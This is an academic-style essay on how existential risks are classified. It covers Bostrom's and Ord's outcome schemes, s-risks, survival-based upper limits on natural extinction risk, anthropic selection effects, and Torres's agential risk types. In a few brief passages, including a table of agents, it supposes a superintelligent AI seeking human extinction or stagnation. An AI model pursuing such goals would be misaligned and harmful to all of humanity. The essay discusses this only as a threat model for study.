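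Other obstacles to recovery would be harder to overcome. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a catastrophe that ruins the environment as well as civilisation, making recovery impossible. Bostrom adds that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or that someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down a civilisation, and nobody could eradicate the knowledge. People could start to rebuild after such a group attacked, but another would eventually destroy what they had built.

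The obstacle would also have to last, because even a small chance of recovery adds up over time. If the survivors had a 1 per cent chance of rebuilding in any thousand years, their chance of not having rebuilt after a million years would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000). This assumes that the chance stays the same and that people survive that long. If they also had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in any thousand years, they would be about as likely to die out before rebuilding as to rebuild. A permanent collapse is therefore most plausible if the obstacle is absolute or if the survivors do not last long. Bostrom left open in 2002 whether a primitive human society is more likely to die out than any other animal species.

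A civilisation might instead collapse and recover repeatedly without ever progressing much further. Bostrom thinks this would need an unusual cause, one strong enough to destroy civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and which returned each time people rebuilt, even if they had learned from earlier failures. If each recovery had a 90 per cent chance of ending in another collapse, the chance of twenty collapses in a row would be only about 12 per cent. The survivors would probably break out of the cycle or die out eventually.

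A tyranny would face the same problem, since it would eventually fall if it had even a small chance of being overthrown each decade. Bostrom suggests that universal surveillance and chemical control of people's brains might reduce that chance to zero.

### Kinds of existential outcome

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds. *Endgame Philosophy* traces their names to T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang. Bostrom's classification refers to "posthumanity", a stage at which people or their successors have far greater abilities than humans have now.

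- **Bangs** are sudden disasters that cause extinction, such as the release of an engineered virus.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently prevent them from reaching posthumanity, perhaps because resources have run out or a world government has stopped technological progress.
- **Shrieks** produce a posthuman world that contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One person whose mind had been copied into a computer might become superintelligent, for example, and impose their own preferences on everyone.
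- **Whimpers** begin with a posthuman civilisation that gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value. This could happen if competition favoured beings that spent all their resources on expansion and none on play or other activities they enjoyed.

These kinds describe outcomes, so one cause can appear under several of them. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek, depending on whether it wipes out intelligent life or creates a poor posthuman world. The list also doesn't cover extinction through a slow decline in human fertility, which would be too gradual for a bang and would not be a crunch because a crunch requires human life to continue.

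The 2013 classification closes this gap by leaving out suddenness. It is based on technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as having capabilities that give economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. It need not do any of these things, as long as it could do them quickly.

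Bostrom defines **human extinction** as humanity dying out before it reaches technological maturity. In **permanent stagnation**, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. He divides permanent stagnation into unrecovered collapse, recurrent collapse and plateauing, in which progress levels off far below maturity.

**Flawed realization** means that humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can feasibly correct this. It is "unconsummated" if humanity never puts the technology to good use. For instance, machines might replace humans and build a rich civilisation but have no conscious experiences, so nobody would enjoy it. It is "ephemeral" if humanity uses the technology well at first, but weaknesses present from the start ensure that things will get worse. For example, humanity might split into competing factions that could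 never reunite.

In **subsequent ruination**, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom thinks this may be unlikely, because a mature civilisation could have settlements on many planets, fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and better foresight. He thinks the main danger would come from hostile aliens or the operators of a simulation in which we live. A civilisation that used most of its potential and then died out as the universe ran down would be an "existential success".

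*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) has a simpler scheme based on what kind of future humanity becomes locked into. It distinguishes extinction (a world without humans), unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (a world where civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value). The table shows the closest matches between the three schemes.

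| Outcome | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation falls and nobody ever rebuilds it | Crunch | Permanent stagnation: unrecovered collapse | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Civilisation falls each time people rebuild it | Crunch | Permanent stagnation: recurrent collapse | Unrecoverable collapse, loosely |
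| A brutal world government stops progress for ever | Crunch | Permanent stagnation: plateauing | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A tyrant with mature technology rules for ever | Shriek | Flawed realization: unconsummated | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Competition slowly destroys what a mature civilisation values | Whimper | Flawed realization: ephemeral | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Aliens destroy a thriving mature civilisation | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Extinction |

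The 2013 scheme splits the whimpers according to whether the fault was there from the start. Bostrom separates them because people alive now might influence how humanity reaches maturity but can do nothing about what happens afterwards.

Some outcomes still fit more than one class. If civilisation collapses and the last survivors die ten thousand years later, humanity has died out before reaching maturity, but it also survived the collapse without recovering. Bostrom accepts that recurrent collapses would end in extinction, so the difference between stagnation and extinction depends partly on how long humanity takes to die out.

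Other outcomes are hard to classify. Greaves describes climate change so extreme that Earth could permanently support far fewer people, although humanity would last just as long. Civilisation might stay intact and pleasant to live in, so none of Ord's three descriptions fits. In Bostrom's scheme, the classification would depend on whether the smaller population ever reached technological maturity and how it used that maturity.

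There is more disagreement about whether a comfortable plateau is an existential failure. A civilisation could abolish war and poverty, keep roughly its present technology for a hundred million years, and still count as permanently stagnant. *Endgame Philosophy* calls it astonishing that merely remaining human could be an existential failure. It argues that technology is not the only route to richer experience, and that nobody knows what much wider education in art and the environment might achieve.

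Bostrom would reply that mature technology could support far more lives, and much longer and better ones, and that without it humanity might not survive once the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. But he also says that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition. If so, the case against a plateau has to rest on the value of what humanity would miss, not on its being called existential.

### Descriptive and evaluative classes

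Extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive classes. Someone who knew all the facts could tell whether humanity had died out or failed to reach maturity without deciding whether either outcome was bad. Identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a value judgement, because both depend on how much of what matters humanity has achieved or lost.

Bostrom compares the concept of existential risk with that of democracy. A jar of pebbles clearly isn't a democracy, but some countries are hard to classify without taking a position on a question of value. Similarly, most people would agree that a future is badly flawed if a small population lives miserably in a ruined environment while powerful technology goes unused. They would disagree more about a future in which people had redesigned human nature.

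Different values can move the boundary a long way. In 2002 Bostrom considered the view that a desirable future must include most of the people alive today. Almost all of them would be dead in eighty years unless medicine greatly extended their lives or they had their bodies frozen for later revival. On that view, even reaching posthumanity smoothly in eighty years would be a shriek. Bostrom did not try to settle whether the view was right.

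The result also depends on the baseline. Bostrom compares a flawed realization with the value humanity could otherwise have achieved. Greaves's formula measures an event against the value people expected beforehand. Suppose humanity was always likely to achieve only a tenth of what was possible, and did so. By Bostrom's standard this would be a flawed realization if nobody could later correct it, but no single event would have caused a large drop in expected value.

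Bostrom counts uncertainty about values as a source of risk because people may be wrong about values as well as facts. He imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed ideal but was badly flawed.

### Disasters that humanity could survive

*Endgame Philosophy* objects to the severity scale on moral grounds. It argues that ranking worldwide suffering below existential risk is callous, and comes close to excusing the historical suffering of oppressed peoples because something of "humanity" survived. Bostrom uses "endurable" to mean that humanity could recover, and in 2002 he had already said that calling a risk endurable is "not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". He described a world war or a ten-year Nazi-style empire as extremely horrible.

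Bostrom also made a stronger claim, that even the worst disasters in history had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. This is plausible only if the total covers all of human history and a very long future. The severity levels do not depend on this claim about quantities, and someone could reject it while accepting the difference between recoverable and permanent harm.

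The chapter also argues that genocide should count as existential under Bostrom's own definition, because people who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human from the world, which permanently limits what humanity can be. The loss is permanent, but to be existential it would also have to be drastic for humanity as a whole, and Bostrom does not say exactly how large a drastic loss is. People who think that much of humanity's value lies in its variety of cultures would set the threshold lower than people who mainly count future lives.

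Past disasters also provide evidence about recovery. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through many of the hardships that others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Researchers who want to know what makes a collapse recoverable could learn from how these communities survived.

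Many of these harms would count as existential on a different scale. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of a person, a community, a country or humanity. It distinguishes threats to survival, threats to basic needs such as water, food and shelter, and threats to well-being. The first two are existential, while the third usually is not. By this definition, the 2021 floods in western Europe were existential for many people and for some small communities in Germany, but not for German society as a whole.

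This scale measures how severe a harm is, whether or not it is permanent. That makes it easier to apply during a disaster, when people may know that they have no clean water but not how long the shortage will last. Some of its thresholds are also measurable. For example, wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity, and scientists generally take 35°C on this measure as the limit of human survival under sustained exposure. But people can be in danger below that limit. Huggel and colleagues note that heat killed people in Europe in 2003 at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C.

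The disadvantage is that "existential" no longer identifies a particular size of disaster, so anyone who uses the word has to say whose existence is at risk. The word also no longer distinguishes recoverable losses from permanent ones. A one-year famine and a permanent end to farming would both count, because both would threaten basic needs.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Bostrom's crushing level includes both death and lives that may be worse than death. In a note to the 2013 paper, he says that, on some theories of value, conditions such as horrible incurable diseases are much worse than not existing. The severity axis could therefore have a further level, which he calls "hellish" but does not explore.

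Greaves's formula shows what the extra level would add. In the earlier example, the future was worth 100 before the takeover and 0 after extinction. If a permanent regime tortured most of the people who ever lived under it, the future might be worth −100. The loss would then be 200, twice the loss from extinction, although both outcomes are in the same cell of Bostrom's grid.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that people discussing the future too often treat extinction and utopia as the only possibilities. Humanity could survive and still spread suffering on an enormous scale, especially if humans or artificial intelligence settled space. If humans died out, the amount of suffering could also vary greatly depending on what came after them.

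DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses "s-risks" to mean risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". The suffering might be a side effect of some large project, the aim of powerful beings, or the result of processes that no agent controlled.

S-risks and existential risks overlap, but neither group contains the other. Painless extinction that left no suffering behind would be existential without being an s-risk. A civilisation that tortured most of its members for ever would be both. If a civilisation spread across many galaxies and most of its members flourished while trillions of others suffered terribly, the outcome could be an s-risk even if humanity had achieved most of its potential. S-risks are defined by the amount of suffering, which need not be permanent, so suffering that ended after a million years could still qualify.

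Which outcome is worst depends on how people weigh suffering against happiness. Greaves notes that views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that early extinction would be bad. Someone with such a view might rank extinction as less severe than a long future in which most people were happy and a minority suffered terribly.

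## Natural and human-caused hazards

Existential risks can be classified by what would cause the catastrophe, as well as by the scope and severity of its outcome. A natural hazard, such as an asteroid, arises without human activity. An anthropogenic hazard arises from human activity, whether or not anyone meant to do harm, so this class includes both nuclear war and greenhouse warming.

The usual natural hazards are asteroids and comets, volcanic eruptions, exploding stars, solar storms and natural climate change. The usual human-caused hazards are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, greenhouse gas emissions, the destruction of ecosystems, artificial intelligence, physics experiments and technologies not yet invented.

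Writers disagree about whether to class diseases that arise in nature as natural hazards. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) includes them, while ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss them among threats that humans cause or are closely linked to. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) puts new diseases and runaway global warming in an intermediate class of risks that depend on complex interactions between humanity and its environment.

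### The argument from survival

Humans have survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years, which would have been unlikely if those hazards often killed whole species like ours. This is good evidence that natural hazards will not soon kill everyone, but it is no evidence about hazards that our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. Many writers on existential risk, including Bostrom, conclude that most of the danger is human-caused.

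That conclusion needs a further premise, because the lack of a long record does not make a technology dangerous. Baum uses a standard formula in which an event that has not happened in n years has a chance of about 1/(3n) in any one year. This gives 1 in 600,000 for human extinction, based on 200,000 years without it, and 1 in 231 for a catastrophe from nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote.

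The nuclear figure is about 2,600 times higher, but only because the nuclear record is so short. The same formula would give any machine first sold last year a one in three chance of causing human extinction next year. Anyone who thinks anthropogenic risk is larger therefore has to explain how particular technologies could cause an existential catastrophe.

### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

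Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how much reassurance our survival gives about natural hazards. Let m be the chance that natural causes of every kind, taken together, wipe out humanity in a given year. If m is constant, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row is:

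(1 − m)^200,000

If the annual probability of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of humanity surviving its roughly 200,000 years so far would be less than one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual probability is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. A longer survival record would lower both limits.

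| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that would make survival a one in ten chance | Yearly risk that would make survival a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

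These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. If m were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of lasting this long. This does not mean there is a one in ten chance that m is that high, because that probability also depends on how plausible the value seemed before anyone looked at the record. Someone who had thought m equally likely to be 1 in 87,000 or practically zero should now give the higher value a chance of about 1 in 11.

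A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 is about 0.7 per cent over a century, and a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1 per cent. Ord (2015), in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, had similarly put the risk from all natural causes together at less than 1 per cent a century, and probably less than 0.1 per cent.

This method covers natural hazards nobody has discovered, which adding up the known ones cannot do. It also works if the risk varied over time, in which case the ceiling applies to the average. It fails if the risk is higher now than in the past.

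The lowest upper limits on natural extinction risk come from the survival of the genus *Homo*, but this is weaker evidence about the risk to a single species. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and *Homo* has lost several, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that our own ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, which would be an early case of human-caused risk.

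They checked their ceilings against the extinction rates of other species. The highest estimate they cite for mammals gives a species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year, and another estimate, based on fossils, is less than a quarter of that. Half of all hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted longer than about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

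All these rates are well below the ceilings based on 200,000 years. But the highest mammal estimate is above the 1 in 870,000 figure for the genus, which is a reason to rely on the looser ceilings. Humans may still be safer than a typical mammal, since they are more numerous, live in more places and eat a wider range of food.

Another check is how often very large disasters occur. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Volcanic eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material are much more common. By one estimate, they occur about once every 17,000 years, so humans have probably lived through a dozen. Toba was the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa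 thrived before and after it.

### Can survivors trust the record?

Nobody could find evidence of a disaster that had wiped out their own ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no observers.

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with an eruption like Toba. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have the eruption, and people would survive on only 5 of those. People would then be living on 55 planets, and would find traces of an eruption on 5 of them. If they treated that frequency as the chance of an eruption, they would estimate 9 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

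The underestimate is larger for deadlier disasters. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history. If they are right, this seriously weakens the argument from survival, because extinction is such an event.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined the problem by modelling how long a species takes to produce people who can study their own past. In their simplest model, this happens by chance and is equally likely in any year. If extinction were also very likely each year, the few species that produced scientists would nearly all have done so early. For example, if extinction took 1,000 years on average and producing scientists took a million, the species that succeeded would typically have needed only about 1,000 years. Their scientists would therefore find a short record of their species' past,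 whereas human scientists have found a long one.

The bias in this model is limited. Without the bias, the chance of surviving t years is approximately e^(−mt), which is nearly the same as (1 − m)^t when m is small. Correcting for the bias raises this chance to at most (1 + mt)e^(−mt), however slowly science tends to arise. At worst, the correction raises the upper limit on annual risk of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

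The model gives a very different result if science needs a fixed amount of time. If no species could produce scientists in under 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is below 1 in 200 million. Explaining our survival in this way therefore requires early science to have been even less likely.

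Modern behaviour, such as making symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago but appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. The pace of human development could evidently vary greatly, although art and tools are very different from science.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the selection effect is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and both seem equally plausible at first. In either case, anyone alive today will find no extinction in their past. But if the risk were 1 in 10,000, almost certainly nobody would be alive today, so the fact that people are alive strongly supports the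 lower figure.

Thomas argues that two effects cancel out for disasters that some people might survive. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would produce, but their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. In Thomas's view, Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on the first effect and neglect the second.

The dispute is therefore about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence. The upper limits on natural extinction risk inferred from humanity's survival need correcting only if people can't use that evidence, and even then the corrections are small unless science takes a nearly fixed time to develop.

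### Comparing natural and anthropogenic risk

A low natural risk does not show that anthropogenic risk is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly estimate the extinction risk from nuclear war, starting from President Kennedy's view that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the upper limit of 1 in 14,000 for natural risk. But the figure of one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year. Survival since then does little to test the estimate, because even with a 3 per cent risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had about a one in ten chance of lasting 77 years.

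In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 6. This includes 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human ones and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of the risk from human causes.

All these figures are Ord's judgements, intended to show only the right order of magnitude. The long survival record of the genus *Homo* supports the natural figure, since it implies a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. The anthropogenic figures have no comparable check. They also include permanent collapse and dystopia, whereas the survival ceilings cover only extinction.

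ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins doubt that several of the human-caused threats could cause human extinction. To do so, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. They think nuclear war is unlikely to do this directly. They also find it implausible that pollution, soil erosion and deforestation could lead directly to extinction, though all of these could leave civilisation less able to cope with other threats.

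Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens at 1 in 30, whereas a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the chance of extinction "extremely low" but did not rule it out. Snyder-Beattie later worked with Ord on the upper limits for natural risk, which are based on how long humanity has survived. Researchers who agree about natural risk can evidently still differ widely about human-caused risk, because they have so little evidence to constrain their judgements.

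They disagree less about the older threats. Ord also thinks that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, and most of his 1 in 6 estimate comes from new or future technologies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins agree that technologies not yet developed may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. They cite a 2008 survey in which experts on global catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent. This is close to Ord's total but supports it only weakly, because the survey answers were subjective too.

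Most of the risk would probably still be anthropogenic even if Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 were a hundred times too high. The anthropogenic risk would then be 1 in 600 per century, while the risk of natural extinction is probably below about 1 in 870 per century. Someone who disagrees has to think either that new technologies are safer than that or that natural hazards have become more dangerous.

### Natural hazards in a modern world

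Baum argues that natural hazards may well have become more dangerous because human society has changed enormously over the past 200,000 years, even though the hazards have barely changed.

A virus that passes from a wild animal to a person is natural in origin, but air travel can spread it around the world. In the distant past, the same virus might have killed one isolated group and left no archaeological trace. Humanity's survival therefore does not rule out natural viruses that would be much more dangerous today. People also make it easier for viruses to cross between species, for example by crowding animals into factory farms. Modern medicine reduces the danger, so the overall change in risk is hard to judge.

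Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that their ceilings still show how much modern conditions would have to add to the natural risk. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the lowest ceiling is right. Most of the danger would then come from human activity, even though the disease came from nature. That would be a large increase to defend, especially as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction.

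An eruption that starves people because food reserves are low also combines natural and human causes, since the number of deaths depends partly on how people store and trade food. Modern societies depend on world trade in a way early humans did not, but they can also send help across oceans. The risk could therefore have risen or fallen since the Toba eruption, and humanity's survival of past eruptions does not show which. Baum cites research suggesting that even a smaller eruption could do disproportionate harm near the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, or in Taiwan, which makes many of the world's semiconductors.

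It is clearer to classify an asteroid by its origin, as a natural hazard, even if people could have deflected it, and to treat the failure to deflect it as a separate fact about the response. If failing to prevent a disaster counted as causing it, every natural hazard would become anthropogenic once people learned how to stop it. An asteroid that was a natural hazard in 1900, for example, would change category as soon as someone built a spacecraft able to deflect it. An asteroid that someone steered towards Earth would be anthropogenic, because the hazard would not exist without human activity.

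Even a small asteroid could set off a human-caused catastrophe. Baum found seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteoroid collision led to some kind of military reaction, and suggested that someone could mistake a similar event for a nuclear attack. Any resulting war would have both a natural and a human cause, and neither would have been enough alone.

Solar storms are Baum's clearest example of a natural hazard whose effects depend on modern technology. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often storms that strong occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. Humans have therefore lived through at least 400 of them, but nearly all came before electrical equipment existed, so that record is no evidence about what such a storm would do to today's power grids and satellites. Existing studies do not suggest that civilisation would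 collapse, but Baum notes that nobody has studied the question explicitly.

The survival record is also weak evidence about permanent collapse. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has never been through an ice age. If natural disasters brought down civilisation once every 10,000 years on average, and one collapse in five was permanent, the yearly risk of permanent collapse would be 1 in 50,000. That is higher than the probable upper limit for natural extinction. These numbers are invented, but 200,000 years of human survival could not rule them out.

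### Does every disaster have a human cause?

The essay *On extinction risk, commons risk, and “natural” disasters* objects to putting natural risks in a separate category. Natural processes create hazards, but whether a hazard becomes a disaster depends on what people do or fail to do. The poorest people are often the most vulnerable because they cannot afford to live in safer places or build stronger homes. Disaster researchers have made this argument since the 1970s, and the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction phased out the term "natural disaster" in 2018.

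Baum finds only one clear case of a purely natural risk among the hazards he surveys, a star exploding close enough to kill everyone whatever they did. For the rest, he suggests it may help to abandon the distinction between natural and human-caused risks, partly because calling a risk natural can distract people from the human weaknesses they could fix.

This is a good argument against calling disasters natural, but a hazard's origin still matters because it helps researchers decide what evidence to use. Geologists can estimate how often eruptions and impacts occur by dating old eruptions and counting craters, regardless of how well people have prepared for them. Most new technologies have no such record. In 2024, for instance, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in all known life and might evade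 human immune systems. Our ancestors never encountered such an organism, so their survival is not evidence of how dangerous it would be.

A hazard's origin is an imperfect guide to what evidence is available about it. The natural record can help assess a human-caused hazard. For example, physicists cite collisions between cosmic rays as a reason to think particle accelerators are safe. Ćirković and colleagues call a well-known version of that argument partly misleading because of observation selection, but their objection fails if Thomas is right. For solar storms, the natural record helps estimate how often they occur but not how much damage one would do today.

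Humanity's long record of survival is most useful for assessing natural hazards that would kill everyone no matter how they lived. Baum accepts that this record makes it reasonable to conclude that any undiscovered hazards of this kind are very improbable.

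## Agents, intentions and the number of people involved

Human-caused hazards include a terrorist releasing a virus, a technician accidentally letting one escape, and a billion drivers burning petrol. No single policy would stop all three, so several writers have divided the class by who would cause a catastrophe, whether they would mean to, and how many people it would take.

### Agents and tools

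Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argued that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but had said little about the people who might use them. Torres uses "tool" to mean any technology that can serve an agent's purposes, and "agent" to mean anything able to choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. A tool can cause a catastrophe only when an agent uses it. For example, an engineered pandemic requires an agent to engineer the pathogen. An agential risk is one that depends on both an agent and a tool, whether the agent acts deliberately or makes a mistake.

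The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2016), which published the paper, compares the problem to being threatened with a gun. The victim would want to know both how powerful the gun is and what the person holding it intends.

Torres supports the argument with two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out a species, but its inhabitants are compassionate and almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Torres thinks Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, even though X would seem more dangerous to anyone who counted only the technologies.

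The example shows that counting deadly technologies can give the wrong answer about which of two worlds is more dangerous. If X has 1,000 of them, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of deliberate use in a given year, its yearly risk is about 1 in 10,000. If the warlike inhabitants of Y have a 1 in 100 chance of using their single weapon that year, Y is a hundred times more dangerous.

Torres's comparison of worlds X and Y doesn't prove that X is safe, because peaceable people also make mistakes. If every deadly technology in both worlds also had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a fatal accident, X would have a yearly risk of about 9.5 per cent and would be more than nine times as dangerous as Y. Torres accepts that error would be the most likely cause of disaster in X but still describes X as extremely safe, which is true only if accidents there are very rare.

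The example also doesn't settle whether governments should focus on agents or tools. Restricting a tool can stop every kind of agent who would need it, including kinds nobody has thought of, whereas studying violent environmentalists helps only against them. But some tools are hard to restrict because they are "dual-use", meaning people can use them for good or harm. Gene editing, for example, could help a scientist cure a disease or help a terrorist create one. As such a tool spreads, it matters more who has it and what they want.

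Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, allows that there may be "one or two exceptions" to the rule that a tool needs an agent. A missile system that fired automatically would come close, since nobody would decide to fire at the time, although somebody would have decided to build it.

### Error and terror

Torres divides agential risks into error and terror according to what the agent intended. A virus that escapes from a laboratory could kill as many people as the same virus released on purpose. Torres thinks far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would want to cause one.

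The number of people with access to a tool matters in both cases. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that if millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, a single irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. If N people have access and each has an independent chance p of setting off the catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

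1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. With a thousand such people, the yearly risk that at least one of them does so is about 0.1 per cent. With 100,000 people it is 9.5 per cent, and with a million it is 63 per cent. Each person's chance includes both deliberate acts and mistakes, so screening out everyone with violent intentions would still leave the chance of a mistake.

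Torres applies this reasoning to home biology laboratories, using a forecast of 9.3 billion people in 2050. If one person in 10,000 had such a laboratory, there would be 930,000 of them. Professionals already make mistakes under strict rules. In an incident that came to light in 2014, a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a strain of bird flu that had killed 386 people since 2003. The incident is good evidence that such mistakes happen, but only weak evidence about extinction, because a contaminated sample is far less serious than a pandemic that nobody survives.

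Some cases combine error and terror. A cult planning to release a deadly germ on a chosen day might release it early by accident. A state might fire enough nuclear missiles to dominate its rivals but misjudge how many would cause a nuclear winter that starved everyone. The state would have intended the attack but not the extinction. Torres describes this as terror on a smaller scale turning into existential error, so the label depends on which outcome the agent intended.

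Kallenborn and Ackerman describe cases in which the attacker has no weapon that could threaten humanity. After a large but conventional terrorist attack, governments might divert money and attention from asteroid preparation to counterterrorism. The attackers would have raised existential risk without intending to or knowing it. Someone could also sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid. The hazard would then be natural, but humanity would die because of the sabotage. A list of agents who control very destructive tools would miss both cases.

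### Who would want an existential catastrophe?

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) asks who would cause an existential catastrophe if the means were available. The longer paper describes a hypothetical future in which everyone on Earth has access to a "doomsday button".

Anyone who deliberately pressed a button that caused human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. Torres calls the combination "true omnicide". Most violent people do not meet both conditions. Suicide bombers generally expect their own side to survive and benefit. States and political terrorists want to rule people or change how they live, which requires survivors.

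An agent could seek permanent stagnation with much less extreme wishes than seeking extinction requires. Someone could try to end industrial civilisation for ever while hoping that nobody died, or could want to rule the world permanently. Torres says that such an agent may be suicidal, omnicidal or neither, but not both, because someone who wanted to die along with everyone else would be seeking extinction.

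On this basis Torres identifies five types of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe.

| Type of agent | Outcome it might seek | Evidence that Torres gives |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) | Extinction or stagnation | Theoretical arguments about how such a system might pursue its goals |
| Idiosyncratic actors, with personal grievances or delusions | Extinction or stagnation | Suicidal mass shootings, and a man who wrecked buildings in his town but killed only himself |
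| Ecoterrorists | Extinction or stagnation | A few violent individuals, within a movement that is overwhelmingly peaceful |
| Religious terrorists | Mainly stagnation so far | Cults that tried to start the apocalypse, and others that committed mass suicide |
| Rogue states | Stagnation | Existing dictatorships, as models for a world government that never fell |

The suicide condition fits human agents better than superintelligence, because a machine might survive human extinction. It also excludes people who expect to be among a few survivors. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, believed its members could survive a coming world war. If such a group had caused human extinction, it would have done so by mistake.

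The evidence for idiosyncratic actors consists mostly of individual cases and guesses about what those people would have done with a more powerful weapon. Torres thinks that the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. But hating a school is different from hating humanity, and the attack doesn't show how they would have treated everyone else. Torres replies that very rare people are the ones worth studying if a single person could one day destroy the world. That is a good reason to study them, but we can't estimate how many there are from a handful of cases.

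The evidence about religious groups is more mixed. Some have tried to bring about the end of the world, and others have killed themselves, as 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult did in 1997. Torres knows of no major group that has set out to destroy both the world and itself.

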